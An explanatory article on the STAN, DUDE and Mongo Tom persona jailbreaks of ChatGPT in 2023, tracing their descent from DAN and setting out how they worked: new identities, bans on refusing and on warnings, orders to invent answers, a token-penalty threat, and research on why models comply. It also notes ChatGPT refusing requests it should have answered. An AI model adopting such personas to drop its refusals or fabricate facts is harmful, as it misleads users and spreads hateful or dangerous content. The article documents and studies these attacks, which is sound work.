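# The STAN, DUDE and Mongo Tom persona jailbreaks of ChatGPT, 2023

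## What were STAN, DUDE and Mongo Tom, and where did they come from?

STAN, DUDE and Mongo Tom are characters that people told the chatbot ChatGPT to play in 2023, hoping it would answer questions in character that it otherwise declined. Each is a block of text, from about 130 to just under 400 words long, that a user pasted into the chat before asking a question. These texts are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot produce what its developer trained it to refuse. They belong to a type called persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a character who isn't bound by the model's rules. STAN and DUDE rework an older persona prompt, DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", and most of what is known about their origins concerns DAN.

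### What ChatGPT refused

OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com Editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) offered the chatbot for free, asked for feedback on its strengths and weaknesses, and said it could, among other things, "reject inappropriate requests".

"Inappropriate" covered many kinds of request. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) describes how ChatGPT was extensively trained not to voice controversial opinions, repeat stereotypes, help with crimes or pretend to know about current events. Vice lists the headings of OpenAI's content policy at the time as hate, self-harm, sex, violence, harassment and deception. ChatGPT could therefore refuse to help with a burglary and, judging by what the jailbreaks promised, could also refuse to say what day it was.

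The refusals came from training on human judgements. Popular Science's *OpenAI’s new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* outlines the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the person and the machine. They then ranked alternative replies from the model, and OpenAI used the rankings to fine-tune it, adjusting it to make the preferred kinds of reply more likely. Where trainers preferred a polite refusal, the model learned to refuse, and this part of the process is called refusal training.

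ChatGPT tended to refuse inappropriate requests, but OpenAI knew from the start that it did so inconsistently. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reports that the company admitted at launch that ChatGPT sometimes complied with requests it should have refused, and that a small rewording could determine whether it answered a question at all. A persona prompt can be seen as a very large rewording. OpenAI also used a separate moderation filter to try to catch some of what ChatGPT failed to refuse.

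The word "jailbreak" comes from phones, where it means unlocking an iPhone to run apps that Apple has not approved. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from the year after ChatGPT's release. They define a jailbreak prompt as one deliberately designed to get past a model's safeguards and draw out harmful content against the vendor's policy. That definition suits a study of security, but it is a bit narrow for the winter of 2022–23, when plenty of people used jailbreaks to get a swear word or a political opinion.

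### DAN, December 2022 to February 2023

Within about two weeks of ChatGPT's launch, users of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT were already role-playing with the chatbot. They traded ways to make it imitate a terminal, or talk like a teenage "mean girl" about Israel and the Palestinians. Some were building deliberately "evil" versions. These posts were read by a 22-year-old electrical engineering student who posted as walkerspider and let reporters use only his first name, Walker. *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) reports that Walker spent about an hour and a half testing his own version. He posted it in December under the title "DAN is my new friend".

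Walker told The Washington Post that he wanted to see whether he could get round ChatGPT's restrictions and to show that they were not especially strict. He said he did not mean to turn ChatGPT evil, "just to say, like, 'Be your real self.'" He described the prompt to Getahun as neutral, since it asked the model to drop its preset restrictions and did not specifically ask for bad content. But DAN's answers were not always neutral, and included a claim that the CIA killed Kennedy and an explanation of the order in which to pull a person's teeth to cause the most pain.

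Sources disagree about who created DAN first. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, dates the first guide to making a DAN to 15 December 2022 and credits it to another Reddit user, Seabout. The Post and Getahun, who both interviewed Walker, credit him, as does Gorrell in *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*. Both may be right, as Seabout may have turned the conversation Walker had posted into instructions. The disagreement hardly matters for tracing STAN and DUDE, because the opening the Post attributes to Walker is the same as the one Know Your Meme attributes to Seabout, apart from a capital letter.

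Users began revising the prompt at once. AfSchool posted DAN 2.0 on 16 December, and sinwarrior made DAN 2.5 after users noticed that words like "inappropriate" in the prompt tended to make ChatGPT drop the character. DAN 3.0, which Getahun credits to David Blunk, came out on 9 January 2023. People kept rewriting the prompt because older versions kept failing, and they suspected OpenAI of blocking them. Walker told the Post that at some point asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough.

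DAN 5.0, which SessionGloomy posted on 4 February, therefore told the model to "immerse" itself in the role. It also added a token game, a fictional score that drops when the character refuses. This was the version that went viral. Its opening followed that of DAN 2.0, according to a post by the prompt's maker reproduced in Know Your Meme's *What Is ChatGPT Dan?* DAN 6.0 and SAM ("Simple DAN") both appeared on 7 February, according to Vice. SAM needed only a few lines, according to Tangermann's *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT*.

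On 6 February, people on r/ChatGPT were asking whether OpenAI had trained the model to resist the word "DAN", and whether they would need to call the character something else. Vice found personas named "PACO" and "Based" in circulation the same week. This is probably the best clue to why anyone would rename a DAN prompt STAN or DUDE, though neither prompt's maker is on record as giving that reason.

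### The three characters and the list that preserves them

The texts of all three survive in *Chat GPT "DAN" (and other "Jailbreaks")*, a page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The user coolaj86 copied them there, below two versions of DAN.

STAN stands for "Strive To Avoid Norms". The character answers as directly as possible, applies no "moral or ethical bias" and leaves out the cautionary note at the end. The prompt instructs ChatGPT to reply twice, once in its usual way and once as STAN.

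DUDE is the more bombastic of the two DAN-like characters. It can do everything at once, has no obligation to OpenAI's engineers or executives, and does not care whether an answer is hateful. Its prompt includes a token game.

Mongo Tom is a foul-mouthed robot who is kind under a tough exterior, cares about people and enjoys a sinister joke. He has no moral restrictions either, but unlike STAN and DUDE, he has a temperament. Of the three prompts, only his includes an instruction to swear.

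The list's keeper, coolaj86, had made a YouTube video on the subject. According to the list's credits, a viewer called "Sape" sent in DUDE by email, and "Mungy" posted Mongo Tom in a YouTube comment. STAN is credited to "one of my YouTube comments", which could mean a comment under the video or one that coolaj86 wrote. These credits record who passed on each prompt, who may not be the person who wrote it. Who first wrote each of the three is unknown. An earlier Reddit post may well exist, since so many DAN prompts were shared there.

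There is also little evidence of when the texts were written. The GitHub page shows the date of its latest activity but not the date it was created. Its present version cannot be older than 7 February 2023, since it includes DAN 6.0. The earliest dated copy, in *Chat GPT "DAN" (and other "Jailbreaks")* (nevertoday, 2024), is from 16 March 2024 and has the same three texts and credits.

DUDE is easier to date than STAN or Mongo Tom. Another GitHub page, *All of it here*, mixes the DUDE prompt with a second one and notes that it was working "as of 05-04-2023" (5 April or 4 May, depending on where the writer lived). That copy has the same misspelling, "anythin", as the one on coolaj86's list, so the two must share a source. The data set *ChatGPT Jailbreak Prompts* includes a "DUDE v2" with the spelling corrected and a new sentence near the top. The data set reproduces the collection of Jailbreak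 Chat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks, and Shen and colleagues date that site's prompts to between February and May 2023. Since this was already a second version, DUDE was circulating by that spring at the latest. STAN and Mongo Tom are placed in early 2023 only because they appear alongside other prompts from that period.

### What the wording reveals about descent

There are no authors to ask, so the remaining evidence is the texts. The comparison below uses Know Your Meme's copy of the December DAN, Gorrell's copy of DAN 5.0, and the copies of STAN, DUDE and Mongo Tom on coolaj86's list.

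| Feature | December DAN | STAN | DAN 5.0 | DAN 6.0 | DUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb that sets up the role | pretend | pretend | immerse | immerse | immerse |
| Double answer | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Order to make up missing information | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Token game: starting score and penalty | none | none | 35, minus 4 | 10, minus 5 | 36, minus 4 |
| Warning that the character's "livelihood" is at risk | no | no | yes | no | yes |
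| "Please" in the reminder to stay in character | no | no | no | yes | no |

STAN's opening is the December DAN's with the name changed. Both have the same greeting, including the lower-case "c" in "chatGPT", the same sentence about breaking free of AI's usual confines, and the same first example of the character's powers, telling the date and time.

One sentence in STAN does not fit a direct descent from the December text, though. It says STAN must never call a request inappropriate and must "make up the information" instead. The December text has nothing similar, but DAN 5.0 has nearly the same sentence, with a blank, "[insert x]", in place of the forbidden phrase. Either STAN's author borrowed the line from DAN 5.0 and ignored everything else that was new in it, or the line in both prompts came from a version in between. The second seems more likely, because SessionGloomy worked from DAN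 2.0, and a STAN that descended from the same December revisions would have this mixture of features.

DUDE's opening matches DAN 5.0 and DAN 6.0 equally well, and all three share a sentence in capitals about not needing to follow OpenAI's content policy. Smaller details suggest that DUDE was based on 5.0. It has the four-token penalty and the line about livelihood, but lacks 6.0's politeness and its rule for winning tokens back. If DUDE was based on 5.0, it cannot be older than 4 February 2023.

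The clearest sign that DUDE was adapted from DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a phrase that someone left in the prompt when changing the name. The prompt explains what the character can do "as the name suggests", which makes sense for DAN but not for DUDE.

A source independent of coolaj86 also supports DUDE's descent from DAN. Shen and colleagues measured how many single-character edits would turn each of their 1,405 prompts into each of the others, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to sort the linked prompts into 131 groups. The group that holds the original DAN and its close variants, which they named "Basic", has both "dan" and "dude" among its ten most characteristic words. The grouping shows that the prompts are similar, but working out who copied whom still requires the dates and the leftover phrase. Neither STAN nor Mongo Tom appears among the keywords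 of the eleven largest groups, but with only ten keywords per group, a STAN prompt could easily belong to one of them without its name being listed.

The Mongo Tom prompt doesn't copy either line of DAN prompts. It opens by proposing a roleplay and goes straight to describing a personality. It shares DAN's general idea of a character who can get past OpenAI's limits, but hardly any of the phrasing. One slight similarity is that the December DAN prompt ends by asking for the date and time, and Mongo Tom's ends by asking for the time in Auckland. That could be imitation, or two people could equally have thought of the same quick test of whether ChatGPT had adopted the character.

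All of this is inferred from the texts. The inference is fairly secure for STAN and DUDE, because whole sentences recur with only the name changed, and nobody would write those independently. Exactly which version each was adapted from is less certain, since people were editing and reposting these prompts every few days and many intermediate versions may be lost.

### Why people wrote them

Several people who made DAN prompts spoke to reporters, and they often mentioned fun. SessionGloomy told Getahun that DAN 5.0 was "just a fun task", partly a test of the filters and partly a contest with other DAN makers over whose post would be more popular. Blunk also spoke of a "fun side", and compared it to cyber security, where breaking things is much of the point. Alex Albert, who ran Jailbreak Chat, told Fortune (2023) that getting the model to give an answer it otherwise wouldn't felt like unlocking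 the next level of a video game.

The other common motive was a complaint that the restrictions went too far. Walker thought they also caught content that "probably shouldn't have been restricted". Blunk agreed that OpenAI should be responsible for its model but found it "too restrictive". None of the makers Getahun interviewed wanted the filters removed altogether.

The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that ChatGPT had "sociopolitical biases" built into it, that DAN made them easier to expose, and that he was helping programmers by bringing failures to light. Vice disagreed about the bias, saying that what he objected to was moderation that kept the model from promoting hate speech and conspiracy theories.

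People explaining a popular prank to a journalist have some reason to sound public-spirited, so the high-minded motives deserve a little more suspicion than the frivolous ones. But PsyPost reports that later research on people who probe chatbots in this way found a similar mix of intellectual curiosity, ethical concern and personal interest, and that many of them saw the work as a public good.

No reporter seems to have identified who wrote STAN, DUDE or Mongo Tom. STAN's ban on closing warnings suggests that its writer found ChatGPT too restrictive and may have been tired of being lectured. Mongo Tom, who is foul-mouthed but kind, seems more like a character someone created because they would enjoy talking to him.

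## How did the prompts try to get past ChatGPT's refusals?

The STAN, DUDE and Mongo Tom prompts all give ChatGPT a new identity and declare that its rules no longer apply, but they otherwise differ a good deal. The table breaks down the texts on coolaj86's list by the purpose of each part.

| Part | STAN | DUDE | Mongo Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| New identity | a character who avoids ChatGPT's norms | another AI model | a swearing robot |
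| Claim that the rules don't apply | yes | yes, several times | yes |
| Ban on refusing | yes | yes | implied: he answers every question |
| Ban on warnings | yes | partly: no talk of policy, morals or ethics | no |
| Order to invent what it doesn't know | yes | yes | no |
| Reminder to stay in character | yes | yes | no |
| Answer format | ChatGPT's reply, then STAN's | DUDE's reply only | a sample question and reply |
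| Penalty for refusing | no | yes, the token game | no |

The STAN and DUDE prompts also ordered the character to invent answers. ChatGPT turned down some questions because it had learned to refuse them, and others because it had no means of answering them, such as what day it was. The prompts didn't distinguish between the two, so a character who could never say no had to make up the answers it didn't have. STAN was even supposed to invent a fact instead of calling a request inappropriate, which was no use to someone who wanted an insult. Neither character could admit ignorance, and users had no easy way to tell whether an answer was a real fact that ChatGPT would normally withhold or a fabrication.

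### What sets each prompt apart

STAN's distinctive feature is that it asks for two answers, one as ChatGPT and one as STAN, so the user can see what the restrictions removed. The format may also have made ChatGPT more likely to answer as STAN, because it could refuse under its own name and still follow the instructions under STAN's. This is a guess about the design, since STAN's creator didn't explain it.

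DUDE's maker argued with the rules at much greater length. He or she called the programming by OpenAI's staff invalid and listed what DUDE doesn't mind: hate speech, discrimination, racism, and offences against respect, kindness and inclusiveness. The list sounds a lot like one of ChatGPT's own refusals, and the maker may have copied one and denied each item in turn. Including it was risky, because words like "inappropriate" had already caused problems for DAN, and DUDE's prompt contains far more such words than STAN's.

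The Mongo Tom prompt is about a third as long as DUDE and has hardly any rules. Its maker describes Tom's personality and then gives a sample exchange, in which a question invites Tom to insult white people and he does so, insulting the questioner too. The example shows how rude Tom should be in fewer words than a paragraph of instructions would take. The prompt ends with a harmless question about the time in Auckland, which tested whether ChatGPT had taken on the character. The question may also have helped the jailbreak work, because once ChatGPT answered it, the conversation contained a reply from Tom before the user asked for anything contentious.

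### The token game

DUDE starts with 36 tokens and loses 4 each time it refuses on ethical grounds. (These tokens are unrelated to the fragments of words, also called tokens, in which a model reads text.) The character is supposed to die when it runs out of tokens, which happens at the ninth refusal. SessionGloomy's DAN 5.0 loses tokens at the same rate but starts with 35, so it also runs out at the ninth refusal, ending at minus 1 instead of zero.

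The token game in DAN 6.0 is shorter and more lenient than DUDE's. Two refusals use up DAN's 10 tokens, but it earns 5 for each question it answers in character, whereas DUDE can only lose tokens. The DAN 6.0 prompt also doesn't threaten DAN with death.

The score existed only in the text of the conversation. ChatGPT composed each reply from that text, so the score was whatever the user or ChatGPT had last typed, if either had typed one. Users also had no power to switch ChatGPT off, so The Washington Post called the threat empty.

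### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The best-known explanation of why such prompts could work is in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two ways that refusal training fails.

Wei and colleagues call one reason jailbreaks work "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a user can word a request so that these aims conflict. ChatGPT usually refuses by saying that something isn't appropriate. STAN's instructions forbid it to say this, so it can't follow them and still refuse in its usual way. Wei and colleagues think the training builds in some trade-off between safety and text prediction. The method OpenAI described for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, rewards answers that people prefer but also penalises the model for moving too far from its original text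 prediction.

They also tested an instruction similar to STAN's ban on refusals, with no character attached. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of a set of harmful requests with this instruction, 3% without it, and none with an inverted version. Extra text alone doesn't explain the effect, so the instruction's content mattered.

The other failure, mismatched generalisation, happens when a model has abilities that its refusal training didn't cover. The paper's main example is Base64, a code that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned the code from its training text, but its refusal training probably included no requests written in it. GPT-4 sometimes answered requests in Base64 that it refused in plain English. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read the code well enough for the trick to work.

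Of the three personas, Mongo Tom is the best candidate for this failure. ChatGPT had presumably been trained on a lot of fiction with foul-mouthed robots, while the people ranking its answers may have seen few conversations with one. If so, it had learned how such a robot talks but not how one should refuse a request. This stretches the scheme a little, since Wei and colleagues put DAN-style role play mainly under competing objectives, but one of their results fits. Claude v1.3, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and it refused every role-play jailbreak they tried. It even refused a harmless question in the same form, as though it had learned to recognise the form of the prompt more than the harm.

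Both ideas remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of the commercial models and claimed only "indirect confirmation". *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for such failures were insufficiently understood.

### ChatGPT as one character among many

Before the model was trained to refuse requests, it learned to predict text from the internet, which meant predicting what all sorts of people and fictional characters would write next. Another explanation is that ChatGPT's polite assistant is one of those characters, and that a persona prompt is a request for a different one.

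*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay people were reading on the forum LessWrong in 2023, argues that training a model to have some quality makes the opposite quality easier to bring out. It is named after Waluigi, the crooked double of Nintendo's Luigi. The essay argues that specifying a character's traits takes a lot of information, while reversing them takes very little. It adds that rules in stories tend to appear so that somebody can break them, and that heroes tend to come with villains who reverse their virtues. If this is right, OpenAI's definition of a courteous assistant also supplied most of what was needed to define a rebellious one like DAN, which the essay calls "the perfect waluigi".

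STAN fits this theory because his maker defined him almost entirely by what he is not. Mongo Tom fits it less well. He is rude where ChatGPT is polite, but he also cares about people, and reversing ChatGPT would not produce that trait.

The author also argued that the switch is permanent. A rebel can pretend to be polite, but a polite character would never talk like a rebel, so one rebellious line would show that the character is a rebel. A commenter objected with a toy example in which the polite character always writes A, the rebel writes A or B with equal chance, and the model starts by giving the two characters equal odds. Each A then doubles the odds in favour of the polite character, and the chance of ever seeing a B is only one half. The author conceded that the objection might be right and later wrote that the transitions "aren't inevitable", though others thought the original claim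 might still hold because a model has a limited memory of a conversation.

ChatGPT did not always stay in character as DAN, which is a better objection than the arithmetic. SessionGloomy complained, in a post quoted in Futurism's *DAN vs ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT sometimes "snaps awake" and stops answering as DAN. When Motherboard, Vice's technology site, asked DAN for the worst word it knew, ChatGPT declined to be excessively harmful "even as DAN". The STAN and DUDE prompts both include a phrase for calling the character back, which would be unnecessary if the character were permanent.

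### What researchers later found inside the models

In 2023, outsiders could judge both explanations only by ChatGPT's answers. Researchers can now read some of the numbers a model computes while processing text, and alter them to see how the output changes. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns in these numbers that control character traits. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) notes that the same patterns are involved whether a trait comes from training or from a prompt, as we would expect if the character explanation were right.

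In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. They called it the "toxic persona". When they artificially strengthened it, GPT-4o answered like a comic-book villain. They then measured it on prompts from Shen and colleagues' wider collection, in which DAN and DUDE fell into the same group. The pattern was strongly active on persona prompts, less active on other jailbreaks and barely active on ordinary instructions. When a persona prompt was paired with a jailbreak of another kind, the persona prompt activated the pattern more strongly about 93% of the time.

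Persona prompts evidently produce a distinct pattern in GPT-4o, but this doesn't establish that the pattern is what makes them succeed. A prompt like DUDE, which lists hateful things the character doesn't mind, might also set off a "toxic" pattern through its vocabulary alone. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) offers slightly stronger evidence, reporting that successful persona jailbreaks activate an "evil" pattern while failed direct requests don't. But the prompts compared differ both in whether they used a persona and in whether they succeeded, and the models had already been trained to have an evil character.

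Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play characters from a list of 275, and recorded each model's average activity in each role. They then subtracted the average across roles from the model's normal activity to get a direction they called the "assistant axis". A model's position along this axis measures how close it is to its default character.

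The researchers then tested 1,100 combinations of a persona jailbreak and a harmful question. Adding the persona raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.5%–4.5% to 65.3%–88.5%, depending on the model. Pushing the models' internal activity towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers. The models usually still engaged with the question but answered harmlessly, and outright refusals rose only slightly, in some of the models. A lighter method, which adjusted the activity only when it strayed too far from the assistant end, cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their performance on tests of ability.

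This is good evidence that persona prompts work partly by moving a model out of its default character. That can't be the whole mechanism, because a good share of the harmful answers remained, and pushing the models away from the assistant end raised the rate only a little.

The results also don't fit the symmetry of the Waluigi theory, because there seem to be many ways for a model to depart from the assistant persona, and only some are harmful. Bards, ghosts and hermits are at the far end of the axis, and a model pushed a long way in that direction tends to sound like a mystic. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but playing the demon led to more harmful answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found something similar using a different method. One pattern in Gemma 3 27B, labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", closely resembles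 GPT-4o's toxic persona, but the three strongest patterns in Gemma 2 each produced a different kind of bad behaviour.

One of Lu and colleagues' experiments resembles Mongo Tom's opening. They gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then asked for something harmful in the next message. The further Qwen had moved from the assistant persona in its first reply, the more likely it was to give a harmful answer to the second message, although the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Tom's remark about Auckland may likewise have made ChatGPT more likely to answer harmful requests that followed. But the role description was still in the conversation in both cases, and it could have been enough on its own.

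The researchers also found that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on its previous position. If ChatGPT was similar, that would help explain why it kept dropping the DAN persona and why prompt makers supplied a reminder to stay in character.

The character explanation is compatible with competing objectives, and one of Wei and colleagues' results is hard to explain by character alone. A persona prompt called Evil Confidant never worked on GPT-4 when they sent it as a user's message, but it worked on 53% of requests when they put it in the system prompt, where a developer's instructions go. Presumably GPT-4 had learned to give more weight to instructions in that position. Marks and colleagues, who favour the character explanation, say they are unsure how complete it is.

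### Was ChatGPT scared?

SessionGloomy had a simpler theory about the token game, telling Reddit that "you can scare it" into saying almost anything. The evidence was a handful of screenshots and other users' reports. Gorrell found those reports mixed at best, with two Reddit comments saying DAN 5.0 didn't work for each one saying it did.

Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that the model picks likely next words, and that in human writing a likely response to a death threat is to act afraid and comply. This is a short version of the character explanation, and it doesn't require the model to feel fear. In February 2023 it was plausible, but nobody had tested it.

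Later work makes the story more believable, but slightly more complicated. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal patterns for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The one for "afraid" became active when, for instance, a user wrote that someone was breaking into their flat. Altering such patterns changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. The researchers stress that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. They also studied a much later model from another company, and didn't try the token game on it.

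Studies conflict on whether threats change what models do. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that threatening or tipping models made no meaningful difference on hard academic tests, but it measured accuracy, whereas DUDE's threat was meant to stop refusals. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that verbal incentives with no real reward behind them had next to no effect. That finding may not apply to the token game's make-believe score, because the study's incentives restated goals the models already had, while the game supplies a new one.

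*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) describes the closest parallel to DUDE. GPT-5.6 Luna had to label texts that didn't contain the answer, so the correct response was "cannot determine". Adding a one-sentence empty threat to remove the annotator for low accuracy raised the share of unsupported answers about people's occupations from 17.0% to 25.7%. Promising payment for giving an answer raised it to 29.3%, though that is closer to DAN 6.0's game than to DUDE's. The parallel is limited because GPT-5.6 Luna was supposed to decline for lack of evidence, while DUDE was meant to stop ChatGPT from declining on ethical grounds.

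None of these studies tested DUDE with and without the token game on the ChatGPT of early 2023, so they can't show whether the game itself had any effect.

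## How did the prompts spread, and what did OpenAI do about them?

DAN went from a Reddit forum to the national press in about two months, but STAN, DUDE and Mongo Tom never reached the national press. They circulated through YouTube comments, GitHub and a website for swapping jailbreaks, and neither Vice nor The Washington Post mentioned them when covering DAN in February 2023. OpenAI's response is harder to trace because the company said almost nothing about particular prompts. OpenAI probably made persona prompts less reliable, and it later relaxed its rules on some of what people had used them for, including swearing.

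### From Reddit to Jailbreak Chat

Walker's December post rose to the top of r/ChatGPT, and other users copied the trick. According to The Washington Post, few people outside the forum noticed, because ChatGPT was not yet widely known. By February ChatGPT was well known, and DAN 5.0 soon reached journalists. Their articles also spread some of the wording, as the Post printed the first lines of Walker's prompt and Vice printed the opening of a later version.

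People could still find prompts on Alex Albert's website, Jailbreak Chat, weeks after newer posts had buried them on Reddit. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes Albert as a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington who set up the site early in 2023. He gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added his own, and the site had a version of DUDE by the spring. Visitors could submit prompts, try them, and vote them up or down according to how well they worked. In February Albert also started a newsletter, The Prompt Report, which he said had several thousand followers by April.

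The site was just as convenient for OpenAI. At least one user publicly suggested that the company consult it when deciding what to fix, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, retweeted one of Albert's posts about jailbreaks. Prompts listed there may therefore have stopped working sooner, though nobody has shown that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the collection.

The list that coolaj86 kept on GitHub was much smaller and had no voting, but anyone could copy it, as nevertoday did. Reddit also had a forum dedicated to jailbreaking ChatGPT, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 200,000 followers by late 2025. It isn't clear when the forum opened, so it may not have helped spread the three prompts at the start.

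### A nastier Mongo Tom

Mongo Tom also appeared in a public data set of short conversations, each with a system prompt describing Tom, a user's question and a reply. The system prompt keeps much of the wording on coolaj86's list, including the sample insult, but leaves out his good side and describes him as caring about nobody and hoping that people hurt themselves.

The questions are mostly simple school questions, such as 2 + 2, a linear equation, or which molecule carries a copy of DNA's code out of the nucleus. Tom swears at the questioner but usually answers. He solves the equation correctly but gets a long multiplication very wrong. His description is menacing, but he adds only swearing and abuse to these answers, and none of it is dangerous.

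When the user types "2/3", Tom drops the act and politely says he can't comply, and he does much the same for "2/30", although no safety policy forbids fractions. The model that wrote the replies may have been reacting to the system prompt or to the lack of a proper question, but it answered other bare sums. Chatbots refuse erratically, so it is hard to tell from a few refusals whether a developer has changed anything.

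Each conversation also appears as a single block of text, a format suited to training a model. Whoever compiled the data set may have wanted a chatbot that always talked like Tom, without the user pasting in a prompt.

### Did OpenAI patch DAN?

A patch here means a change to the model or its filters after which a known jailbreak stops working or works less often. OpenAI didn't announce a patch for DAN and declined to comment on the jailbreak to Vice or the Post. The closest it came to an official statement was in December 2022, when Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, told the Post that OpenAI had become much better able to respond to users' feedback and was updating ChatGPT's model every week.

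Most of the evidence for patching therefore comes from users. Within days of Walker's post, some of them found that ChatGPT refused certain questions even as DAN, including questions about covid-19, and that telling it to stay in character didn't help. Later they found that asking it to "pretend" was no longer enough. Vice reported that users wrote a new DAN each time OpenAI blocked the last one, and that OpenAI "appeared" to have recently added more filters.

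ChatGPT as DAN refused to tell Vice the worst word it knew. It also declined to reveal a government secret, replying that it had no access to classified information, which was presumably true. A prompt like DAN 5.0 was supposed to make it invent an answer anyway, so the prompt had failed, but the reply is poor evidence of a new safety measure.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) go back to December 2022. No entry from then through March 2023 mentions DAN, jailbreaks or filters. The table compares the listed changes with what DAN's makers were doing.

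| Date | Change OpenAI listed | DAN at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2022 | "less likely to refuse to answer questions" | first guide the same day, DAN 2.0 the next |
| 9 January 2023 | general improvements, better factuality | DAN 3.0 the same day |
| 30 January 2023 | better factuality and mathematics | DAN 5.0 five days later |
| 7 February 2023 | none | DAN 6.0 and SAM |

The December 2022 update was meant to make ChatGPT refuse less, so the prompts' history is not simply a series of updates that broke DAN and new versions written in response. The Decoder guessed in *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022) that OpenAI had trained the model further on feedback from its first weeks in public.

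Such an update could still have broken DAN by accident. OpenAI's post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (16 February 2023) compared shaping a model's behaviour to training a dog. Reviewers rated answers using fairly broad guidelines, and the model generalised from their ratings to requests nobody had foreseen. Engineers therefore had no line of code they could delete to block DAN. More training on one kind of answer might unintentionally change how ChatGPT responded to DAN, and training aimed at DAN might fail against the same prompt with a few words changed.

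The lack of a mention in the release notes is also weak evidence. The notes list three updates to the model in the six and a half weeks from 15 December to 30 January. If OpenAI was updating it weekly, as Murati said, about half of the updates went unlisted.

Chance is a bigger problem for the users' evidence. ChatGPT chose its words partly at random, so the same prompt could work in one conversation and fail in the next. If a prompt worked half the time, one user in eight would see it fail on their first three attempts. On a busy forum, that would be a lot of people with a reason to post that OpenAI had blocked it. Running one prompt many times under each version of ChatGPT and counting the refusals would have given better evidence than screenshots of single conversations. Users could have done this because ChatGPT showed its version at the bottom of the screen ("ChatGPT Dec 15 Version",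 for example).

Still, chance doesn't easily explain why the trouble seemed to get worse over two months, or why "pretend" became less effective. Rivalry between DAN's makers can explain some of the new versions, but probably not all. OpenAI had an obvious motive to resist DAN and was changing the model often, so it most likely made ChatGPT harder to fool with this kind of role play. It is unknown whether OpenAI set out to stop DAN in particular.

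There is no public record of a patch aimed at STAN, DUDE or Mongo Tom. If ChatGPT became more resistant to prompts that use "pretend", the change should have weakened STAN more than DUDE, whose prompt uses "immerse". DUDE's second version may have been written because the first had stopped working, but it could just as well have been written to tidy up the prompt.

### What OpenAI said in public

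OpenAI said more publicly in the spring. When GPT-4 arrived in ChatGPT on 14 March 2023, the company said it had stronger restrictions than earlier models on what it would answer. Metz reported that the Evil Confidant prompt seemed to work on GPT-4 only occasionally, while the original model might still explain how to pick a lock. At first only paying subscribers got GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in its notes for that day that free accounts had no updates, so free users still had the model that was easier to jailbreak.

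An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how people used them. But users who kept sending prompts that broke its policies, for instance to produce hateful or illegal content, could be warned, suspended or banned. Brockman wrote that OpenAI was considering paying people who found weak spots, or setting up a network of "red teamers", who attack a system to find its faults. He added that "democratized red teaming" was one reason OpenAI released its models.

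These statements are compatible, but together they meant that a persona prompt could be a useful bug report or a breach of the rules, depending on what it asked for and how often the user sent it.

### Letting ChatGPT swear

OpenAI also offered people some of what they wanted. In its February 2023 post, it admitted that ChatGPT refused some requests it should have answered and answered others it should have refused. The first admission largely matched Walker's complaint, although OpenAI didn't mention DAN. It promised an upgrade that would let users customise ChatGPT's behaviour, even to produce answers that other people, including OpenAI, might strongly disagree with. It said there would always be limits, partly because unlimited customisation could help malicious users and partly because it could produce chatbots that flatter people's existing beliefs.

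The persona prompts combined requests that deserved very different treatment. Vice quoted a jailbroken ChatGPT that swore while adding one and one. It also described DAN prompts that produced both a list of words common in racist and homophobic arguments and a claim that a strong dictator should replace democracy. A developer could allow the swearing without allowing the rest, but in early 2023 a user who wanted a ruder ChatGPT might well have used a prompt that also told it to drop every other rule.

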